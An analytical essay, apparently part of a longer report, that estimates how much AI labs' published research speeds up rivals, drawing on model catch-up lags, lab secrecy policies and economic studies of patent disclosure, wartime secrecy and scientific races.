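Rivals announced a match for GPT-4 about as quickly as they had for GPT-3, and they nearly matched o1 much faster, although OpenAI had explained its method only for GPT-3. If the lack of a written method had been their main obstacle, we would expect GPT-4 and o1 to have taken them longer. Five lags from different years can't prove much, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that a paper on a large model typically saves its readers a year or more.

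The o1 case also gives a rough upper limit on how much time a published method could save. DeepSeek needed four months without OpenAI's method, so having it on the first day could have saved four months at most. The real saving would have been smaller, because a lab that knows the method still has to train the model. Epoch AI uses three months as an example of how long a new training run might take. If DeepSeek's run took that long, an o1 paper would have saved it about a month.

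For GPT-4 the ceiling is about a year, but a shortage of compute probably accounts for much of that. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. PaLM, Google's largest model before it, took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ by the rule of six operations per parameter per token, so GPT-4 used roughly eight times as much. If Google's training runs had grown 5-fold a year, it would have reached GPT-4's compute

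ln(8.3) / ln(5) ≈ 1.3 years

after it finished PaLM in November 2021, or in about March 2023. Add the seven months that OpenAI spent between training and release, and Google would have had a comparable product in October 2023, even if it had known all of OpenAI's methods from the start. That leaves only about five months of the year for secrecy to explain. Google could have spent faster than the trend, of course, and it was Anthropic that overtook GPT-4 first, so this calculation is only a guide to the size of the effect.

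### The gap in 2026

No model since GPT-4 has kept the lead for anywhere near as long. The Decoder reports that o1 had the next-longest time at the top of Epoch AI's index, at just over three months. The top model has changed 17 times since Claude 3 Opus took the lead, and the median time in first place is about seven weeks. A model can also lose first place to its own developer's next release, so the median doesn't quite measure how long rivals take to catch up. The gaps between successive leaders have also become smaller, which makes each advance easier to match.

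A better way to measure catching up is to compare the leading closed models with the best open-weight ones, whose parameters anyone can download. Developers of closed models publish little about how they train them, so open-weight developers mostly have to work without papers from their closed rivals.

| Published | Measured by | What the models had to do | Open-weight models behind by |
|---|---|---|---|
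| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Many kinds of test | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Many kinds of test | 4 months |
| August 2026 | The UK government's AI institute | Cyberattack and defence tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Cyberattack and defence tasks | 6 to 7 months |

The UK figure comes from Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) and the others from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The true gap may be wider than the general measures suggest, because developers can tune their models to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared public and private tests and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would make a four-month gap closer to eight months.

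Individual lags also vary widely around the average. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150.0 on Epoch AI's index when it came out in August 2025. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6 in April 2026. That is a lag of eight months, twice the average, though the margins of error on both scores are much larger than the difference between them.

Estimates of the gap go out of date quickly. In May 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put China 6 to 12 months behind the United States in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later Moonshot released a model that rivalled the best from Anthropic and OpenAI on key tests, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Those tests may not have measured the capabilities Amodei had in mind, so he may still have been right.

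The research firm SemiAnalysis thinks a single trend is misleading. It says the gap opens whenever a leading lab finds a new approach, and closes as others work out what the lab did. It has counted three such cycles: early scaling, reasoning, and agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves. It concludes that "nothing stays secret forever." This account fits GPT-4 and o1 well, but we can't tell from it whether a paper would have closed the gap sooner.

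### Why a secret method isn't the same as no paper

OpenAI kept the methods behind GPT-4 and o1 to itself, but everyone could see that they worked. Epoch AI calls the result a "four minute mile" effect, after the running barrier that others soon broke once one man had done it. A lab that knows a goal is within reach will put more people and compute into it. Similarly, a small academic team came close to reproducing the protein-folding program AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, despite limited public information about how DeepMind had built it.

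Rivals can also learn from a product through distillation, which means training their own model on its answers. In some ways this gives them more than a paper would. Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens are enough to pass on much of R1's ability, and that the Chinese company MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic has accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot of distillation.

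Distillation has limits. On a set of hard science questions, R1 scored 71.5%, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on its answers scored 62.1%, and a 1.5-billion-parameter one scored 33.8%. Copying answers also doesn't replace reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through its own attempts. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation lets a lab use several times less compute, but not ten times less. Part of today's short gap therefore comes from distillation, which a lab in 2017 could not have used to catch up.

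The later rivals also had more money and more reason to hurry. In 2020 Google could have built something like GPT-3 but hadn't made it a priority. By September 2024 every leading lab was already convinced that a better language model was worth paying for. The quick response to o1 is therefore good evidence about the value of a recipe, but poor evidence about the value of persuading managers, which may have been GPT-3's main effect.

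This makes the comparison most useful for separating the effect of the GPT-3 paper from that of the GPT-3 product. It supports a fairly small speedup from the paper, in line with the estimate of two to four months. It hardly helps with the Transformer or Chinchilla, because a rival without those papers would have had no working product to motivate it.

Even when rivals can see a product, they need extra compute to work out the missing details. Epoch AI points out that MiniMax and another Chinese lab, Zhipu AI, still use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs. So they can't simply be copying finished recipes. A full set of papers from the leading labs would presumably spare them some of those experiments, although nobody has estimated how many.

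### What the labs decided to stop publishing

OpenAI was the first lab to become more secretive about its research. Shortly after GPT-4 came out, Ilya Sutskever told The Verge that the company had been wrong to share its research so openly. He argued that if AGI is going to be extremely powerful, "it just does not make sense to open-source". He gave danger as the reason, while the GPT-4 report also cited competition. Either reason would lead to the same secrecy, so we can't tell from OpenAI's behaviour how much each one mattered.

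Google's reason was more openly commercial. Jeff Dean had run his department like a university for years, according to Slashdot's *Google Shared AI Knowledge With the World*, and its researchers had published nearly 500 studies since 2019. At a meeting in February 2023, he said OpenAI had kept up by reading Google's papers and told his researchers to hold off on publishing. Google would now release a paper only after it had had a chance to use the findings in its own products, according to Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*, citing the Washington Post.

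In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had added a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, in an article excerpted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). Researchers often had to convince several colleagues before they could publish. Three former employees said DeepMind was most reluctant to release work that competitors could exploit or that made Google's Gemini models look bad. One researcher still at DeepMind couldn't imagine the lab releasing something like the Transformer paper today. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports DeepMind's reply that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute.

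Anthropic has been wary of publishing for longer. In a 2023 statement on AI safety, it said it generally doesn't publish research on making models more capable, because it doesn't want to speed up progress. It does publish a good deal of safety research.

Labs showed no sign of returning to openness in 2026. In January, Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, said there was "so much commercial pressure" that labs could no longer share some things as openly as before, which he called a shame but understandable (Albergotti, 2026, *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*).

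These policies show what the labs believe, and those beliefs carry some weight because secrecy has drawbacks for them. A six-month embargo would be pointless if DeepMind expected rivals to find the same results within weeks. At the current pace, six months is long enough for the lead to change three or four times. But the labs know no more than anyone else about what would have happened without a given paper. Google tightened its rules three months after ChatGPT embarrassed it, and nearly six years after it published the Transformer. A company in that position might blame its openness for a setback caused mostly by its own slowness to build products. An embargo can also serve purposes unrelated to rivals' progress, such as hiding Gemini's weaknesses.

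### Why they still publish

In a 2025 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Dean and Noam Shazeer, who both worked at Google at the time, whether the company should have kept the Transformer to itself, given how much money other companies had made from it. Shazeer didn't regret publishing. He said Google probably needed to see how big the opportunity was, and that it often saw this from what other companies were doing. He also expected AI to make the world so much richer that one company's gain needn't be another's loss. Still, he said, "these days we do publish a little less" (Patel, in *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer*).

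Shazeer's first point suggests that the Transformer paper was not a pure loss for Google. If OpenAI's success with the design convinced Google to take it seriously, then the paper eventually sped up Google too. Shazeer had every reason to defend his most famous work, but Google's slow start with the Transformer and its alarm at ChatGPT fit what he says.

Dean described a sliding scale for what Google publishes. Google might not publish a technique it considers critical. It puts other work into a product first, then either publishes it or gives a less detailed account. Dean's example was the night photography in Pixel phones, which Google explained in a full research paper after adding it to the phones. Google shares a third group of results openly because it gains from a field in which everyone shares. The papers Google still publishes are therefore a poor sample of its research, since the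 results most useful to competitors are missing or late.

Recruitment is another reason to publish, as Bostrom had predicted. The data company Zeki found that in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, DeepMind's share of research and advanced-engineering hires dropped from 49% to 18.6% between 2022–23 and 2025–26. Zeki's researchers think that the stricter publication rules may have weakened one of the lab's main attractions. But current and former staff who spoke to Nolan stressed large cash offers, poor morale and the chance to get shares in companies about to go public. People leaving DeepMind most often went to Anthropic, which isn't known for publishing its training methods. Secrecy may have led some researchers to leave DeepMind, but it can't be the main reason for the departures.

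People inside the labs disagree about whether secrecy slows AI down. Staff at top labs tended to tell Albergotti that it makes no difference, because people change jobs so often that the research might as well be public. Albergotti reads Hassabis as disagreeing, though Hassabis didn't quantify the effect. Both views could be right about different rivals. Researchers who move among a few rich labs take ideas with them, but a university group or small company that can't hire them has only what the labs choose to publish. McGrew says that at OpenAI he would sometimes read an academic paper and realise that the researchers had "rediscovered this thing that we found a long time ago".

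## What do studies of secrecy and disclosure in other fields show?

Every rival lab could read the four AI papers as soon as they came out, so there is no control group of similar labs that went without them. Economists have found better comparisons in other fields, where a law, a war or a new library changed who could read certain research for reasons unrelated to its value.

### Publishing patent applications sooner

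A patent gives an inventor a temporary monopoly in exchange for a public description of the invention. In 2000 the US patent office still kept each application secret until it granted the patent, which took about three and a half years on average. A 1999 law required it to publish most applications 18 months after filing, starting with those filed on 29 November 2000. Twenty-six Nobel laureates had opposed the rule, arguing that it would harm inventors and lead to fewer inventions.

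Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2022), in *Patent Publication and Innovation*, compared about 317,000 US patents with European "twins" covering the same inventions. The European office had always published applications after 18 months, so the new US law requiring the same affected only the American twin. Over ten years, the law raised the number of later patents citing the American twin by 14.7% relative to the European one.

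Across all US patents, the average wait for a first citation also fell, from 30–33 months after filing to 27–29 months. The comparison with European twins gives a larger drop of 20% to 29%, depending on the method and the number of citations counted, or roughly six to nine months for a first citation. Of the results in these studies, this comes closest to measuring a counterfactual speed-up, the time a rival gains from a publication.

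The law brought publication forward by about two years according to the working paper, and by about a year and a half according to the 2023 version by Hegde and colleagues. Each month of earlier publication therefore brought the first citation forward by between an eighth and half of a month. If AI papers worked the same way, DeepMind's six-month embargo on strategic papers would delay its rivals by about three weeks to three months.

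That ratio could be too high, because inventors can't cite an application they can't see, so some citations would have come earlier even if nobody had worked any faster. It could also be too low, because the European office was already publishing the same inventions and American engineers could have read them there. The wait for a first citation fell more, by 37%, for inventions whose matching application was in Japanese, which few Americans could read.

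Hegde and Luo (2018), in *Patent Publication and the Market for Ideas*, found that the same law also led biomedical companies to license inventions about ten months sooner. A company has to understand an invention before it pays for it, so earlier licensing is better evidence than citations that people were reading the applications. But a company may take years to build anything with an invention it has licensed.

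Some of the benefit came from avoiding duplicate work. After the law, the most similar patents became slightly less alike, while more distantly related ones became more alike. Hegde and colleagues think that inventors stopped duplicating work they could now see and borrowed more from neighbouring areas. Companies in fields with long patent delays also increased their research spending. Publication 16 months earlier was associated with a 4% rise.

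### Opening patent libraries

Before the internet, people could search the full text of US patents only at the patent office's headquarters or at one of a few libraries (20 in 1975). The office then set out to open at least one such library in every state. *Disclosure and Subsequent Innovation* (Furman, Nagler and Watzinger, 2021) compared the areas around 45 new patent libraries with those around 267 libraries that held other government documents. In the five years after a patent library opened, inventors within 15 miles filed 18% more patents than would be expected from the comparison areas. With other control groups, the estimated increase ranged from 8% to 20%.

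The libraries probably didn't open in places where invention was about to take off anyway. Big Rapids, Michigan, got its library before San Francisco did, and some librarians told Furman and colleagues that they had applied partly for the annual training trip to Washington.

More than half of the increase in patents came from those with words that were new to the region but had already appeared in patents elsewhere. Patents with words new to the whole country didn't increase. This suggests that the libraries helped local inventors catch up with existing ideas but didn't advance the state of the art. New words are a crude measure of originality, though. The Transformer might have scored low on it, since most of its parts already had names.

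In their strictest test, Furman and colleagues compared places that got a patent library only with places that would get one later. Patenting still rose by 13%. When they split the firms by age and size, the gain was clear only for young and small ones, presumably because large firms could already send someone to Washington to read patents.

Pfizer's antibiotic Zithromax shows how much a single document can sometimes matter. Pfizer had tested more than 2,000 compounds since 1974 and was close to giving up in 1980. Then its chemists found a Yugoslav company's patent at the patent office, on a molecule with the properties they wanted. Pfizer applied for a patent on a modified version six months after the Yugoslav patent came out. Its position had been a lot like OpenAI's in early 2017, because it had a clear goal but lacked something it needed to reach it. But this case is exceptional, and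 reading patents usually saves much less time. In a survey by Harhoff that Furman and colleagues cite, inventors put the average saving at 25 hours in chemistry and 3 in electrical engineering.

### Wartime secrecy orders

During the Second World War, the US patent office ordered inventors to keep more than 11,000 applications secret, under threat of a fine or prison. It lifted most of the remaining orders on 30 November 1945, so an inventor who applied in 1940 might have had to stay silent for five years, and one who applied in 1945 for only a few months.

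Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used this difference to estimate the effect of secrecy. He couldn't simply compare secret patents with public ones, because officials had chosen the more important inventions to keep secret. The secret patents later received more than one and a half times as many citations as typical patents of the same type and year. Comparing the methods AI labs publish with the ones they hide would raise the same problem.

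Gross found that among firms outside the government's wartime research programme, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited than those filed in 1940, relative to public patents of the same type and year. He found no effect among the programme's contractors, and no clear effect when he combined the two groups. A result in only one part of the data needs some caution, but there is a sensible explanation. Contractors could get permission to share secret inventions, especially with military suppliers, so the people most likely to build on them may have known about them anyway. Leading AI labs can similarly learn about each other's unpublished work when their researchers gossip and change jobs.

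Inventions kept secret for less time received more citations from patents filed three to four years later, but the difference then faded. Gross concludes that secrecy deprived the country of a generation of follow-up inventions but didn't make people forget the ideas permanently.

The patent secrecy orders hid documents, delayed patent rights and could stop a company from selling its invention. To do something comparable, OpenAI would have had to withhold both the GPT-3 paper and access to the model. The orders were also unusually effective at keeping secrets, as new technical words from the secret patents became more common in books only from 1945. AI labs have less power to enforce secrecy because they can't threaten to imprison friends an employee confides in.

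### Scientists cut off by the First World War

Before the First World War, a leading German chemistry journal reached Harvard about 26 days after publication, but by 1917 it took about 500 days. After the war, scientists in the Allied countries boycotted their German and Austrian colleagues, officially until 1926.

Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, compared scientists whose fields had relied on the best research from enemy countries, such as American biochemists, with scientists whose fields had relied on research from home, such as American biologists. After 1914 the biochemists' output of papers fell by about 30% relative to the biologists'.

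The war disrupted science in other ways, but both groups worked in the same country. The results also held when Iaria and colleagues left out chemists, who did the most weapons work. Scientists kept citing the enemy's pre-war papers about as often as before, so they probably stopped citing newer papers because they hadn't seen them, not because they disliked the authors.

Scientists who had relied on the most-cited 1% of foreign papers lost at least twice as much output as those who had relied on the top 3%, and productive scientists lost far more than less productive ones. The four AI papers would surely belong in the top 1%, and the rival labs had excellent researchers, so an average across all papers and readers probably understates the papers' effect on those labs. But the biochemists lost access to nearly all new research from several countries, along with conferences and personal contacts,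 so losing one paper would have done much less damage.

### Converting the results into months

Changes in output convert roughly into time. Inventors who produce 18% more patents finish a year's usual output in about 10 months (12/1.18), and scientists who write 30% fewer papers take about 17 months (12/0.7).

| Study | Change in access | Effect | Rough equivalent in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hegde and colleagues | Publication 18 to 24 months sooner | Faster first citation | 3 to 9 months gained |
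| Furman and colleagues | Patent library opens nearby | 18% more patents | 2 months gained per year of work |
| Gross | Shorter wartime secrecy | Nearly 15% more likely to attract a citation | No conversion possible |
| Iaria and colleagues | Enemy countries' new research lost | 30% fewer papers | 5 months lost per year of work |

These figures give a sense of scale, but they can't replace the estimates for the AI papers. They average over thousands of inventors and scientists, most of whom weren't racing anyone. For OpenAI or DeepMind, we need to know how soon one strong competitor could build one particular thing, and we can't work that out from counts of patents or citations.

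AI papers also reach their readers much faster, since a lab can read a rival's preprint on the day it appears and news of an important one spreads within days. Furman and colleagues found in a 2018 working paper that patent libraries stopped boosting local invention after the internet arrived, because a nearby library no longer gave anyone an advantage. Similarly, AI labs could all read the Transformer paper at about the same time, so we can't compare labs that got it early with labs that got it late.

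AI papers would also benefit different readers than patents do. Patent libraries helped small firms most, but a small AI lab may lack the chips to use what it reads. EleutherAI, for example, lacked the chips to use the GPT-3 paper.

An AI paper may be more useful to a competitor than a patent. Companies have reasons to write patents vaguely, and some engineers avoid reading them because knowingly infringing one carries more legal risk than doing so unknowingly. Google's Transformer paper, by contrast, came with detailed settings and working code.

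### How often do two teams make the same discovery?

A publication saves rivals little time if someone else is about to publish the same thing. In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton collected 264 cases in which more than one person or team independently made the same discovery, but we can't tell from his list how often this happens because it leaves out the discoveries that only one team made.

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, calculated how often teams raced each other in structural biology. Scientists in this field work out the shapes of proteins and other large molecules and deposit each finished structure in a shared database, which usually keeps it hidden for two to six months until the paper comes out. Hill and Stein counted a race whenever a second team deposited the same or a very similar structure before the first team's became public.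 About 5% of projects between 1999 and 2017 (3,279 of 67,297) were in such a race.

In one race, a team at the University of California, Irvine, deposited the structure of an enzyme complex on 27 March 2013, and a team in Leiden deposited theirs a week later. Irvine's structure became public in June and Leiden's in August. Leiden's work shows what would have happened without Irvine's publication, which we can't see for the AI papers. If Irvine had kept its structure secret, other scientists would have waited two more months for one. Leiden had finished before Irvine's structure became public, so the publication saved Leiden no time.

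The 5% counts only near-ties, and more teams would have found the same structures given another year or two. Hill and Stein estimate that a team has a 3% chance of losing to a rival between submission and publication. If that window lasts four months and the risk stays constant, a team that waited a year would have about a 9% chance of being beaten, and one that waited two years about 17%.

That figure is probably too low for important results. In *Race to the Bottom* (2025), Hill and Stein found that the most promising protein structures attracted more competition and that teams finished them faster. Kellogg Insight (2025) reports that teams in the most competitive races deposited their structures two months sooner than teams working on less important proteins.

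Structural biology is also unusual because each problem has one right answer and nearly everyone uses the same method. Scaling laws and the Chinchilla rule are somewhat similar, since careful labs measuring the same thing should get similar results. The MIT-led group published its scaling laws only four months before OpenAI. The Transformer, by contrast, was one of many designs researchers could have tried, and Facebook's translator came close but was not the same discovery.

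Scientists overestimate how close their competitors are. Hill and Stein surveyed 822 structural biologists, who on average expected a 27% chance of being scooped between submission and publication, nine times the actual rate. AI researchers may make the same mistake. The OpenAI employee who found it nerve-racking to hold back GPT-3 may have been worrying about a rival that didn't exist, and people who say someone else would soon have found the Transformer may also be wrong to assume a rival was close.
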